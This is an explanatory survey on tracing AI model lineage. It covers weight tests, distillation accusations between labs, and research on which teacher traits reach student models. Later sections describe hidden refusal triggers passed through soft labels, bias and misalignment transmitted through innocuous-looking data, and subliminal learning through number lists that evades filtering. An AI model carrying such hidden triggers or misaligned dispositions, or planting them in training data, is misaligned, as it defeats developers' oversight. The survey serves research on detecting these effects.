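Weight tests are well suited to accusations about copied weights. Zhu and colleagues checked one such accusation, about Miqu, a 70-billion-parameter model leaked from the French company Mistral. Miqu's up-projection p-value was below $2.2\times10^{-308}$ when tested against Llama-2-70B. The same test gave 0.571 for Llama 3.1-70B, which has the same architecture as Llama-2-70B but a separate origin.

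A dispute in July 2025 was harder to settle. Huawei had presented its mixture-of-experts model, Pangu Pro MoE, as its own work. Yoon and colleagues argued that Huawei had converted Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B into a mixture of experts and continued training it. Their evidence was the correlation between the layer-by-layer standard deviations of the two models' attention matrices. It averaged 0.927 (0.867 for the query matrices, 0.928 for the keys, 0.939 for the values and 0.973 for the outputs), compared with the 0.3 to 0.7 that was usual in their sample. They found similar patterns in the MLP matrices.

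Huawei denied the accusation. Bin Adil and Aamir report that the repository with the analysis then went offline, and that no neutral party could rerun the analysis while the international press covered the dispute.

A score as high as Pangu's 0.927 is clearly not rare among unrelated models. Chen and colleagues later applied the same method to 27 pairs of models from different developers. Only 12 pairs scored between 0.3 and 0.7, and the other 15 scored higher. Five scored above 0.927, including Llama-2-7B with DeepSeek-LLM-7B at 0.956 and Llama-3.1-8B with Mistral-7B at 0.952. The 27 pairs come from only eight models, so the exact proportion of unrelated pairs that score this high is uncertain.

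If nearly every real descendant would score at least 0.927, as 5 in 27 unrelated pairs do, then a score that high is about five times as likely for a descendant as for an unrelated model. It would raise an initial 10% estimate of the chance of copying to about 38%. That is enough to justify a closer look, but not the charge of fabrication that Yoon and colleagues made.

A more direct comparison of the weights would be better evidence. AWM aligns two models' embeddings before comparing their attention matrices, and it gave all 27 of these unrelated pairs less than 0.01 on a scale up to 1. It gave 0.67 to Mistral-7B and Mixtral 8x7B, a mixture of experts from the same company. Chen and colleagues class those two as members of one series, but the other pairs in that class scored below 0.09, so some of Mixtral's weights very likely come from the Mistral line. AWM can apparently still detect a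 dense model's attention weights after the model is converted to a mixture of experts. A score near 0.67 for Pangu and Qwen would strongly support the accusation, and one near zero would be strong evidence against it.

Either result would be relevant to the dispute because the accusation concerned inherited weights. It would provide little evidence about whether Huawei's engineers had trained Pangu on text generated by Qwen, which Yoon and colleagues had not alleged.

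### What evidence accompanied accusations of distillation

Other accusations in 2025 and 2026 concerned outputs and relied on a different kind of evidence. When DeepSeek's models drew worldwide attention in early 2025, OpenAI announced that it was reviewing evidence that DeepSeek "may have improperly distilled" its models (Liu, 2026, *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*). In a letter to a US House committee dated 12 February 2026, OpenAI described continuing efforts by DeepSeek to "free-ride" on American laboratories and said that Chinese companies used intermediaries to get around access restrictions (Computer Weekly, *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*). Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying* notes that American companies such as OpenAI had not explained these claims in detail.

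Anthropic gave more detail eleven days after OpenAI's letter, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It accuses DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed the accounts to the companies using internet addresses, information attached to the requests, shared infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other firms. It linked some accounts to individual researchers at DeepSeek and others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, but it did not report any comparison of weights.

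Records like these can show who collected a model's answers, but they are weaker evidence of how the answers were used. Anthropic inferred that the answers were for training because the prompts were repetitive, numerous and concentrated on a few valuable skills. The evidence is strongest for MiniMax, because Anthropic noticed the traffic before MiniMax released the model it was training, and the timing matched MiniMax's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Even so, the records cannot show how much of a finished model's ability came from Claude.

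A weight test would not fill this gap. Anthropic could privately compare Claude's weights with any weights the accused companies have published. But if those companies pretrained their models from their own initializations, the expected result is no match, whether or not they trained on Claude's answers. A strong match would suggest that someone had stolen Claude's weights, which is a different and more serious accusation.

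Later accusations followed the same pattern. In June 2026, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign against it so far. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run Global Times, quotes an expert who calls distillation a common industry technique and the accusation an attempt to hold back China's progress.

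In July the White House's science and technology office accused Moonshot of using Claude's data to improve its Kimi K3 model, according to Infobae's *OpenAI acusa a Moonshot AI de lanzar más de 10.000 ataques* (2026). Moonshot denied making Kimi K3 by distillation. Researchers pointed to the lack of evidence for the government's claim, according to Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (2026).

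On 30 September OpenAI accused people linked to Moonshot of a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning. It based the accusation on records of about 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. OpenAI could not tell whether all the operators belonged to one group, and said the attempts had not necessarily succeeded. Even a successful attempt to collect outputs would not show that a model was trained on them.

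Anyone with the published weights can check the claim about Pangu without help from Huawei, but the claims about distillation depend on private records that only the accuser can fully inspect.

### Two meanings of "lineage"

Some disagreements about whether a student belongs to its teacher's lineage come from different definitions of "lineage". Zhu and colleagues' definition excludes descent through generated data. Chen and colleagues start from a broader definition, in which relationships between models arise from shared initialization, data and optimization, and they mention distillation among the ways derivative models spread. Under that definition, a student that learned from a teacher's text has something in common with the teacher, but the scores Chen and colleagues compute depend only on weights.

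Some licences use the broader meaning of "derivative". The terms Google published with its first Gemma models in 2024 include any model trained on Gemma's outputs to perform similarly, and they explicitly mention distillation and synthetic data. Such a model, if trained from scratch, would be a derivative under Google's terms but an independent model under Zhu and colleagues' definition. A negative weight test would therefore not be a defence if its developer were accused of breaking the terms.

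Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 also covers outputs. It lets developers train other models on Llama's text, but the name of any such model they distribute must begin with "Llama". Liu notes that most leading providers of closed models, including Anthropic, ban distillation of their models. These rules apply to the use of a model's outputs, whatever weights the student model started from.

The narrow definition is practical because an outsider can test it on two files of weights. It suits questions about copied files and about licences that cover only copies and modifications. The broad definition suits the question of where a model's behaviour came from, but checking it usually requires training records or a comparison of behaviour. An auditor who reports "no shared lineage" should at least say which definition they tested, because a reader worried about an inherited flaw will probably assume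 the broad one.

### Counting families as independent cases

The distinction also affects research unrelated to licences or theft. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a trait such as flattering the user tends to arise by itself in language models. She knows that fine-tunes of one base model are not separate cases, so she uses weight tests to sort public models into ten families. She finds the trait in eight of the families.

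If the ten families are independent cases, she would estimate that the trait arises in 80% of them, with a 95% confidence interval from 44% to 97%. The result would also be very hard to explain if the trait were uncommon. If it arose in only one family in five, the chance of finding it in at least eight out of ten would be

$$\sum_{k=8}^{10}\binom{10}{k}(0.2)^k(0.8)^{10-k}\approx0.00008$$

or about 1 in 13,000. She might conclude that something about language models in general produces flattery.

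Now suppose that seven of the eight families with the trait had trained on the outputs of a single chatbot, T, which flatters its users. The weight tests gave her no hint of this, since T's weights are in none of the families. Only three families had no contact with T, and one of those has the trait. The estimate for families without a teacher is now one in three, with a confidence interval from 1% to 91%. If the trait arose in one family in five, the chance of finding it in at least one of three would be

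$$1-(0.8)^3\approx0.49$$

so the result is no longer surprising. T itself is arguably a fourth case, since it got the trait from somewhere. That would make two cases out of four, which would happen about 18% of the time at the same rate.

Sorting models by weights avoids counting every fine-tune separately, but it can still treat models that learned from the same teacher as independent. In Zhu and colleagues' collection, for example, Vicuna v1.1 and v1.5 belong to different families, but both learned from ChatGPT's outputs. A behavior that both picked up from ChatGPT would look as if each had developed it independently.

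The seven taught families still provide some evidence. Some of them might have developed the trait without T, and the researcher could check by testing their base models, which were not trained on T's answers. If the base models already flatter people, T is not the source. If the trait can't pass through outputs at all, the seven families are separate cases and her original estimate of 80% stands.

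## Traits that pass through the content of generated data

Flattery is visible in text, so a student trained on chatbot T's answers would probably learn to flatter. More generally, one might expect a student to learn a trait to the extent that the teacher's sampled outputs express it. Under this expression rule, a student would pick up its teacher's tone, which is present in every answer, but not a habit the teacher shows only on subjects missing from the training data.

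Training a capable student from scratch is expensive, so most experiments on language models fine-tune an existing base model. The most informative experiments use a base model from a different family than the teacher's, which rules out inherited weights as the explanation for any shared traits.

### Skills and reasoning style

*What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (Ojha, Li and colleagues, 2022), an early study of image classifiers, found that students could come to resemble their teachers in more than accuracy. They could locate objects in the same way, make mistakes on the same deliberately altered images and ignore the same changes to an image.

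Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) reached a more pessimistic conclusion about skills in the first prominent study of chatbots, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA models on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations, most of which users had posted online. Crowdworkers rated about 70% of the best students' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better, but the students had mainly learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA did so 13% of the time and the fine-tuned model 81%. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%.

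Knowledge passed from ChatGPT to the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA only when the training data targeted it. Before this training, LLaMA correctly answered 20% of the trivia questions in a standard test. Training on the broad conversations lowered this to 15%, while training on about 6,000 trivia questions and answers written by ChatGPT raised it to 27%, close to ChatGPT's 31%.

Developers have since distilled reasoning skills using data that shows the reasoning step by step. In an experiment in *R1dacted* (2025), a study of DeepSeek's R1, training on 1,000 worked solutions raised Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct's score from 77.0% to 84.6% on a set of 500 mathematics problems, and from 33.8% to 41.9% on graduate-level science questions. Its score on a harder mathematics competition stayed at 16.7%. The model may already have had some of the necessary knowledge and learned from the solutions how to use it.

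Working habits can pass in the same way. SWE-agent-LM-32B is a programming agent made by fine-tuning a Qwen model on records of Claude 3.7 Sonnet repairing software. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compares 284 of the teacher's runs with 498 of the student's. The student used every type of action the teacher used, but in a more predictable mix, with 0.41 bits less entropy. The study suggests that imitating the teacher's procedure could help the student succeed, but the evidence is weak, because successful runs shared 20.4% of the teacher's patterns of tool use and failed runs shared 19.3%. The available tools limit what any agent can do, so the shared actions may not all come from Claude.

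*Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) separates out the teacher's contribution by scoring each sentence of the student's reasoning under two models, the teacher and the student as it was before distillation. It attributes a sentence to the teacher if the teacher gives it a much higher probability than the original student does, though the original student could still have written it.

### Tone, phrasing and claimed identity

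Style is one trait that can follow the data instead of the weights. In an experiment from *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers fine-tuned base models from two companies, Llama3.1-8b and Gemma2-9b, on the same collection of ChatGPT dialogues. A classifier trained to tell the two models' answers apart was 96.5% accurate before this fine-tuning and 59.8% accurate after it, where guessing would give 50%.

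The researchers then fine-tuned two copies of one base model, Qwen2.5-7B, on different sets of responses. A classifier told the copies apart with 98.9% accuracy. A weight test would group the models the opposite way, linking the two Qwen students to each other and showing no relation between the Llama and Gemma students.

Developers don't always disclose whose outputs they used, so evidence about commercial models is less direct. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, had 34 models from 11 companies write stories, news articles and opinion pieces, then asked other language models which company's model had written each text. The three best detectors, Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, were right about 98% of the time or more for texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

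The same detectors attributed at least 89% of the texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to Claude. Desai and colleagues checked the detectors' explanations and found that they had mistaken most of the other open-weight models for Claude probably because they did not recognise them and named a familiar company instead. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 were exceptions. All three detectors noted a dry wit in the two models' texts that they also noted in Claude's, and found it much less often in earlier Kimi and GLM models. Fable 5.2 had correctly named Moonshot for 93% of the texts by Kimi K2.5 and 77% of those by Kimi K2.6.

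This is good evidence that the newer models write more like Claude, but weaker evidence of deliberate distillation, which Moonshot denies for Kimi K3. A model could also learn the style from Claude's answers on public web pages.

The result also depends on which candidates a classifier can choose from. *Who's Behind the Text?* (2026) presents ATLAS, a classifier whose only candidates are GPT, Claude and Gemini. ATLAS attributed 92.9% of the texts by a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to Claude, and the model's name confirms that it was distilled from Claude. For a 4-billion-parameter Qwen student, the figure was 76.4%. ATLAS also attributed 85.2% of Kimi K2.6's texts to Claude, although Fable 5.2 recognised most of that model's texts as Moonshot's. Moonshot was not one of ATLAS's candidates, and ATLAS rejected all three candidates for only 0.1% of the texts.

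Students sometimes also claim to be their teachers. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) calls this identity confusion and collects public examples, such as Google's Gemini-Pro claiming in Chinese to be Baidu's Wenxin. After the Chinese company iFlytek's Spark model directed a user to an OpenAI developer page, iFlytek blamed a widely used dataset. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) uses false identity claims as a sign of distillation, but warns that models can also pick them up from web pages or make them up. Phi-4, which Microsoft trained on a large amount of synthetic data, did not score highest on this test.

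In a controlled experiment, a teacher model passed a false identity to a student model through training data that did not contain the identity's name. For *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026), researchers instructed a Qwen teacher to adopt one of five identities, removed all mentions of the identity's names from its outputs, and trained a Gemma student on the rest. After the researchers corrected for the effect of ordinary Qwen data, the student ranked the assigned identity first in every case. The text may still contain other clues after the names are removed, because a Qwen model that has been told it is GPT might also write more like GPT.

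### Refusals and safety behaviour

DeepSeek's R1 gives stock replies to many questions about Chinese politics, or refuses to answer them. *R1dacted* collected 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored, excluding any that other companies' models had flagged as unsafe. It then tested the same prompts on the six smaller models that DeepSeek had made by training Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 of R1's outputs. These models censored only 0.15% to 0.30% of the prompts.

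The expression rule would explain this if DeepSeek's training data rarely included political questions. To see whether a few censored answers would have changed the result, the researchers added some about Taiwan to the 1,000 worked solutions, fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on the mixture, and tested the student on 200 other questions about Taiwan.

With 10 censored answers in its training data, the student censored 82.0% of the test questions. With 30, which made up less than 3% of the training examples, it censored 95.5%. The censorship also spread to other sensitive subjects. The student still outscored the original Qwen model in mathematics and science, so it had learned those skills and the censorship from different parts of the same dataset.

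This strongly supports the rule, but a student trained on data that expresses a trait may not end up with more of it. Gudibande and colleagues found that their students became less toxic as they trained on more of ChatGPT's text, because the students learned to decline as ChatGPT does. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, tried to transfer refusals and got the opposite result. They fine-tuned three students on replies from OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages.

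| Model | Unsafe answers before | Unsafe answers after |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini (teacher) | 3.1% | – |
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 13.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% |

The rise for Llama was within chance variation, but the other two persisted when Zhang and colleagues repeated the training with different random seeds. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning damaged the students' existing safety training. All three students also got worse at arithmetic word problems, which fits this explanation. The data may have contributed too, since a model that graded the teacher's replies classed only 57.2% as simple refusals and 33.1% as careful discussions that came close to harmful content. Removing these discussions made two of the students safer.

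The change in a student's refusal rate combines what it learns from the teacher with what it loses from its earlier training. Separating the two effects would require a control student fine-tuned for just as long on text unrelated to safety.

### Factual errors and social bias

A planted error is easier to trace than a natural one. *ErrOPD* (2026) trained a teacher to replace the seventh ID in a list with a fixed ten-character string that did not appear in the input. The teacher did so in 18.5% of 800 samples. The paper then used this teacher to train another Qwen3 model by on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher supplies probabilities for each token.

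Under one training objective, the student learned to depart from the real ID but not to write the teacher's false one. Training could reinforce the later characters of the false ID only in texts where the student had already written the beginning, which rarely happened. The result fits the expression rule if we apply the rule to the training texts rather than to everything the teacher could have written.

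Student models also make errors when they learn a teacher's confident manner without the knowledge that would justify it. Gudibande and colleagues' students often gave wrong answers in ChatGPT's assured tone. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) describes students that lost the ability to answer some questions after distillation and gave fluent but false answers instead. It attributes these false answers partly to overconfidence passed on by the teacher.

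The evidence on social bias is less consistent. *LLM See, LLM Do* (2024) reports experiments in which students trained on teachers' answers to neutral prompts. When Llama-2-7B learned from Llama-2-13B, its score for bias about disability rose from 7.71% to 13.88%. But other students became less biased after learning from teachers more biased than they were. Neutral prompts may not bring out much of a teacher's bias, in which case the changes could be side effects of fine-tuning.

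*Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (2026) compares ordinary teachers with misaligned ones, meaning models trained to behave badly. Data from an ordinary teacher reduced the student's bias. Creative writing that a misaligned teacher produced from a prompt calling for bias raised the student's bias score by about 22 points, and code from such a teacher raised it by 4.5 to 13. The effect was much weaker when teacher and student came from different model families. According to the study, the text contained no explicit bias, so a developer reading it would probably not have noticed the problem.

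### Traits that models share without a teacher

Shared human-written training data make it hard to infer distillation from behaviour, especially when the trait is a common error. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares models' answers to multiple-choice questions and finds that two models often choose the same wrong answer. More accurate models agree more often in this way, which would be expected if they learn the same misconceptions from the same sources.

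The most extreme example in the study is a pair of models from Google and the company Writer. On the questions that both got wrong, they chose the same answer 99.87% of the time, although neither company has announced any connection between them. The answers alone don't show whether unrelated models can agree almost perfectly or these two have an undisclosed connection.

A faulty test can also make models agree. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examines 160 questions that all 37 models answered incorrectly. On one question all 37 chose the same wrong option, and on six others 36 did. If the models had picked among the nine wrong options at random, about 23% would have chosen the most popular one. The study found that some of this agreement came from flaws in the test.

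An arbitrary trait is better evidence that a model learned from a particular teacher than a common misconception is. If two models both produced the ten-character string from the *ErrOPD* experiment, overlap in their ordinary training text would be a poor explanation. For ordinary traits, researchers need controlled experiments that vary the teacher and keep the student, the questions and the training procedure the same.

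### Abilities and triggers that outputs do not show

A model can also have an ability that its outputs no longer show. Developers sometimes train a model to stop using a dangerous skill, which is called unlearning, but a little further training usually brings the skill back. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether a suppressed ability passes to a fresh student model.

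They pretrained a language model with 100 million parameters on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a model with 300 million parameters on English and arithmetic. They then suppressed the Korean in the first model and the multiplication and division in the second. One of their three methods trains the model to spread its probabilities evenly over all tokens whenever it processes the unwanted material. It had the following effects:

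| Ability | Before suppression | After suppression |
|---|---|---|
| English (loss, lower is better) | 4.94 | 4.99 |
| Korean (loss) | 3.47 | 12.38 |
| Addition and subtraction (accuracy) | 87.5% | 79.5% |
| Multiplication and division (accuracy) | 86.75% | 1.25% |

The models follow the Gemma 2 design, which normally has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens. Guessing evenly among that many tokens would give a loss of $\ln 256{,}000 \approx 12.45$, so the first model's predictions in Korean had become almost useless.

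Lee and colleagues distilled each suppressed model into a student with the same architecture and new random weights. They used soft labels on text that included the unwanted material, so the students received the teachers' full probabilities on Korean as well as English. The researchers then trained all the models on the suppressed subject for up to 500 steps, trying ten learning rates and keeping the one that restored the most ability.

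The suppressed models relearned quickly, but their students learned much more slowly, in some cases at nearly the same rate as a model pretrained without data on the subject. The suppressed models had kept something in their weights that helped them relearn, and it did not pass to the students through their outputs.

Another experiment shows even more clearly that models can behave alike while their weights differ. Lee and colleagues trained a model on English alone and used it to teach two students, one that already knew Korean and one that started with random weights. Both learned to match the teacher's probabilities almost exactly, on Korean text as well as English. When training on Korean began, the student that had once known Korean relearned it quickly, while the other was about as slow as the teacher.

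Partial inheritance had an intermediate effect. Lee and colleagues mixed a suppressed model's weights with random noise before distilling its outputs back into the damaged copy:

$$\theta=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}}+\alpha\beta N$$

Here $N$ is the noise, $\beta$ sets its size, and $\alpha$ sets how much of the original to remove. The larger $\alpha$ was, the more slowly the repaired model relearned the suppressed subject. For Korean, resistance to relearning grew roughly in proportion to the computing time needed for the repair.

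Weight ancestry is therefore the right thing to trace for suppressed abilities. If a public model has a hidden dangerous skill, its fine-tunes probably have it too, while a student trained from scratch on its outputs probably doesn't. However, these experiments used small models, and a teacher whose suppression is incomplete may still reveal part of the skill.

When a teacher has a hidden trigger, its probabilities can reveal more than its text. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen and Gemma teachers to refuse almost every request that contained a trigger, such as a particular number or a combination of common words. The teachers answered other requests normally. The researchers then distilled them into students from the same families, using 3,000 number lists or 3,000 ordinary questions.

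Students trained on the teachers' text refused 1.7% of triggered requests on average, compared with 2.2% for untrained students. Some of the students trained on text had started from the same base model as their teacher, so sharing starting weights did not help transfer the habit. Students trained to match the teachers' probabilities refused 20.5% on average, and 85.5% in the most successful case.

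The difference makes sense if the teacher's refusals are rare outside the trigger. Suppose a teacher refuses an ordinary question once in 100,000 times. The chance that at least one refusal appears in 3,000 sampled answers is

$$1-(1-0.00001)^{3000}\approx0.03$$

so a student trained on text will almost certainly see none. A student trained on probabilities sees the small chance of a refusal at every question. The most successful trigger combined the common words "name", "difference" and "many", and an ordinary question that contained one of them may have raised the chance of a refusal without producing one. For soft labels, the expression rule therefore has to count the probabilities as part of the output.

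One result in the same study fits the rule less well. When Mansurov and colleagues fine-tuned teachers on questions from a science benchmark, students trained only on the teachers' number lists improved on that benchmark by an average of 3.2 points, a small gain equal to about six of the test's 198 questions. They ran a control for only one student, which gained 3.5 points from the benchmark-trained teacher and 2.0 points from a teacher without that training.

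### Misaligned attitudes

The most serious challenge to the rule comes from an experiment on how models weigh human safety against their assigned goals. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) used 22 short scenarios to train one version of Qwen3-32B to accept a risk of harm to people and another to avoid it. In a separate test, where a model must choose between its business objective and human safety, the first version avoided harm in 24.9% of cases and the second in 56.3%.

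Both versions then answered the same questions in science and other technical subjects. Tang and Yen kept only correct answers, and the data contained no harmful requests or refusals. They fine-tuned students from other model families, including IBM's Granite-4.1-8B, as well as the older Qwen2.5-7B, on these answers. The students of the Qwen3-32B teachers got better at these kinds of questions but also moved towards their teacher's attitude.

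| Share of cases in which the student avoided harm | Qwen2.5-7B | Granite-4.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Student of the harm-avoiding teacher | 58.7% | 51.5% |
| Student of the harm-accepting teacher | 31.0% | 28.1% |
| Difference | 27.7 points | 23.5 points |
| Difference after excluding divergence tokens | 19.6 points | 9.5 points |

Shared human-written data cannot explain the gap, because the two teachers started as the same model and answered the same questions. Inherited weights cannot explain it either, at least for Granite. But when Tang and Yen repeated the experiment with teachers made from a Mistral model, the two Granite students hardly differed. Even with the Qwen3-32B teachers, the students' willingness to comply with harmful requests did not change consistently.

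To find out what transmitted the attitude, Tang and Yen looked for divergence tokens. These are tokens in the answers that one teacher, given the preceding text, rates most likely and the other does not. Only about 2% of tokens qualified, and they were often ordinary words such as "how" or "rather". Excluding them from training substantially reduced the difference between the students, while excluding the same number of other tokens did not.

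Neither paraphrasing the answers with another model nor later safety training removed the effect. After one form of that training, Qwen2.5-7B avoided harm in 39.3% of cases if it had learned from the harm-accepting teacher, compared with 52.1% if it had learned from the unmodified teacher.

Whether this breaks the expression rule depends on what "express" means. The answers differed statistically, so they expressed the attitude in the broadest sense. But if any statistical difference counts, the rule can hardly be wrong and is of little use to a developer deciding whether a dataset is safe. In the narrower sense of content a reader could recognise, the rule correctly predicts what happened with R1's censorship, the suppressed Korean and the triggered refusals in sampled text. It fails for the attitudes in Tang and Yen's experiment, which passed through correct answers to technical questions.

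## Traits that pass through data that does not mention them

The attitudes in Tang and Yen's experiment passed through correct answers to technical questions. Traits can also pass through text that can carry far less meaning, such as lists of numbers. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) named the effect in which a student acquires a teacher's trait from data with no evident connection to that trait.

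Experiments from 2026 found exceptions to the apparent rule that subliminal learning requires a teacher and student with the same base model. An auditor who uses weight tests to rule out shared ancestry therefore can't also rule out this kind of transfer. In these exceptions, the amount of transfer depends heavily on how the student learns from the teacher.

### Owls, numbers and misalignment

Cloud and colleagues make a teacher by giving a model a trait, either through fine-tuning or through a system prompt (instructions that precede the conversation). In their best-known experiment, they write in the system prompt that the model loves owls. They ask the teacher to continue short lists of numbers, and they discard every answer that is not a plain list in the required format. They then fine-tune an unmodified copy of the original model on the remaining lists and ask it about its favourite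 animal.

*LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), Nature Asia's press release on the later version in *Nature*, reports that students mentioned the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students of a teacher that had no favourite. The comparison shows that training on just any list of numbers does not have this effect.

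Harmful traits passed in the same way. Students trained on a misaligned teacher's numbers gave harmful answers, even though Cloud and colleagues had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. In another experiment, they trained students on a misaligned teacher's step-by-step reasoning about mathematics problems, keeping only correct solutions with harmless reasoning. These students still became misaligned, while students of well-behaved teachers did not.

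Later work found more such traits. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that had learned to count letters passed some of this skill to a student through answers to ordinary instructions. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) repeated another of that study's experiments, in which the teacher answers in French whenever a question contains a woman's name. Students picked up this trigger from the teacher's probabilities on lists of numbers. A trait can also reach a different kind of system. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026), an image generator drew a student's favourite animal more often when that student processed its text prompts.

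Cloud and colleagues checked whether the filters had missed hints of the trait by reading the data and by asking language models to identify the trait, but neither method worked reliably. They also tried students with a different base model from the teacher's, which should have been able to learn from any hint with a general meaning. Numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher affected a GPT-4.1 nano student but not a Qwen2.5 student, and the trait also failed to pass between most pairs of different GPT models.

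GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were the exception. Cloud and colleagues think OpenAI probably trained both from the same checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights). If so, they share weight ancestry and a weight test should link them, but only OpenAI has the weights needed to check.

### Why a shared starting point helps

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about models that start from the same weights, $\theta_0$. Suppose the teacher takes one gradient step of size $\varepsilon$ to reduce some loss $L_T$, such as a penalty for not naming owls:

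$$\Delta_T=-\varepsilon\,\nabla L_T(\theta_0)$$

The student then takes one gradient step, $\Delta_S$, that brings its outputs closer to the teacher's. The inputs can be anything, including inputs that have nothing to do with owls. If both steps are small enough, then

$$\Delta_S\cdot\Delta_T\ge 0$$

so the student does not move away from the teacher. Unless the product is exactly zero, the step also reduces the student's own value of $L_T$, although the student never trained on that loss.

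The proof is short if the student minimizes the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. This version uses the one-step algebra in *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (Zhang and Chen, 2026). Let $J$ be the matrix that shows how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly.

1. The teacher's step changes its outputs by about $J\Delta_T$.
2. The student started with the teacher's old outputs, so $J\Delta_T$ is also the gap it has to close. Its gradient step, with learning rate $\eta$, is $\Delta_S\approx\eta J^{\top}J\Delta_T$.
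3. The product of the two steps is therefore $\Delta_T\cdot\Delta_S\approx\eta\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2$, which cannot be negative.
4. Since $\Delta_T$ points down the slope of $L_T$, the student's step changes $L_T$ by about $-\frac{\eta}{\varepsilon}\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2$, which cannot be positive.

If the student matches probabilities instead, an extra matrix appears between $J^{\top}$ and $J$, but it can't make the product negative either.

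A model with two weights shows why the shared start matters. Suppose its score for owls is $w_1+w_2$, its output on a number task is $2w_1-w_2$, and the teacher and student both start with both weights at zero. Training the teacher to score owls higher raises each of its weights by 0.1, which also raises its number output by 0.1. The student is trained only to match that number output. This training moves its weights in the direction $(2,-1)$, say by 0.02 and $-0.01$, which raises its owl score by 0.01.

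Suppose another student has the same formula for owls, but its number output is $-2w_1+w_2$. Training it to copy the teacher's numbers raises that output by changing $w_1$ by $-0.02$ and $w_2$ by $0.01$, which lowers its owl score by 0.01.

The effect on the student is proportional to the link between numbers and owls in the teacher multiplied by the same link in the student. If the models start from the same weights, the two links are equal, so their product is a square and cannot be negative, whereas different starting weights can give a product of either sign. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, derive the equivalent result for networks with many outputs, where a matrix of the form $MM^{\top}$ replaces the square.

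In this theorem, the starting point means the weights from which both the teacher's special training and the student's distillation begin. For a language model, these are usually the weights of a pretrained base model. Two models initialized with the same random weights but pretrained separately do not share a starting point in this sense.

### From one step to a whole training run

The theorem covers one small training step by each model, while real training takes thousands. It also assumes that the student is trained on the teacher's exact outputs, so it does not strictly apply to sampled numbers, let alone filtered ones. It gives the direction of the effect but not its size.

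Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested subliminal learning over many training steps in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs that played no part in the teacher's training. The student started from the teacher's initial weights and was trained only to copy the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. It never saw a digit in training, but it recognised 55% of digits on average, where guessing would give 10%.

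At each step, Kitkana and Arora compared the gradient for copying the teacher with the gradient for recognising digits. The cosine between them was positive on 78% of steps but averaged only 0.0075. When the researchers removed the shared component from each update, the student copied the extra outputs just as well, but its accuracy on digits fell to 10%. This very small alignment, repeated over many steps, therefore accounted for nearly all of the transfer.

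Students that start from the same weights as their teacher do not always pick up its traits to a noticeable degree. Zhang and Chen trained teachers to confuse trousers with sandals in pictures of clothing, then had students with the same starting weights copy the teachers' outputs on handwritten digits. Small fully connected students picked up about 41% of the teacher's rate of confusion, but convolutional students, which process an image patch by patch, picked up almost none. A change in the teacher's weights can pass to the student only if it affects the outputs the student copies.

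The student also does not need to share all of the teacher's starting weights. In *Learning Through Noise*, Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026) used a similar digit experiment but gave the student new random weights in its hidden layers, or even a different architecture. The student still learned to recognise digits if it shared the teacher's output layers and had enough extra outputs to copy. With a new random output layer for the digits, it did no better than chance. The student must turn what it has learned into answers the way the teacher does, and in this experiment it could do so only by inheriting part of the teacher's weights.

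### Disputes about the student's training

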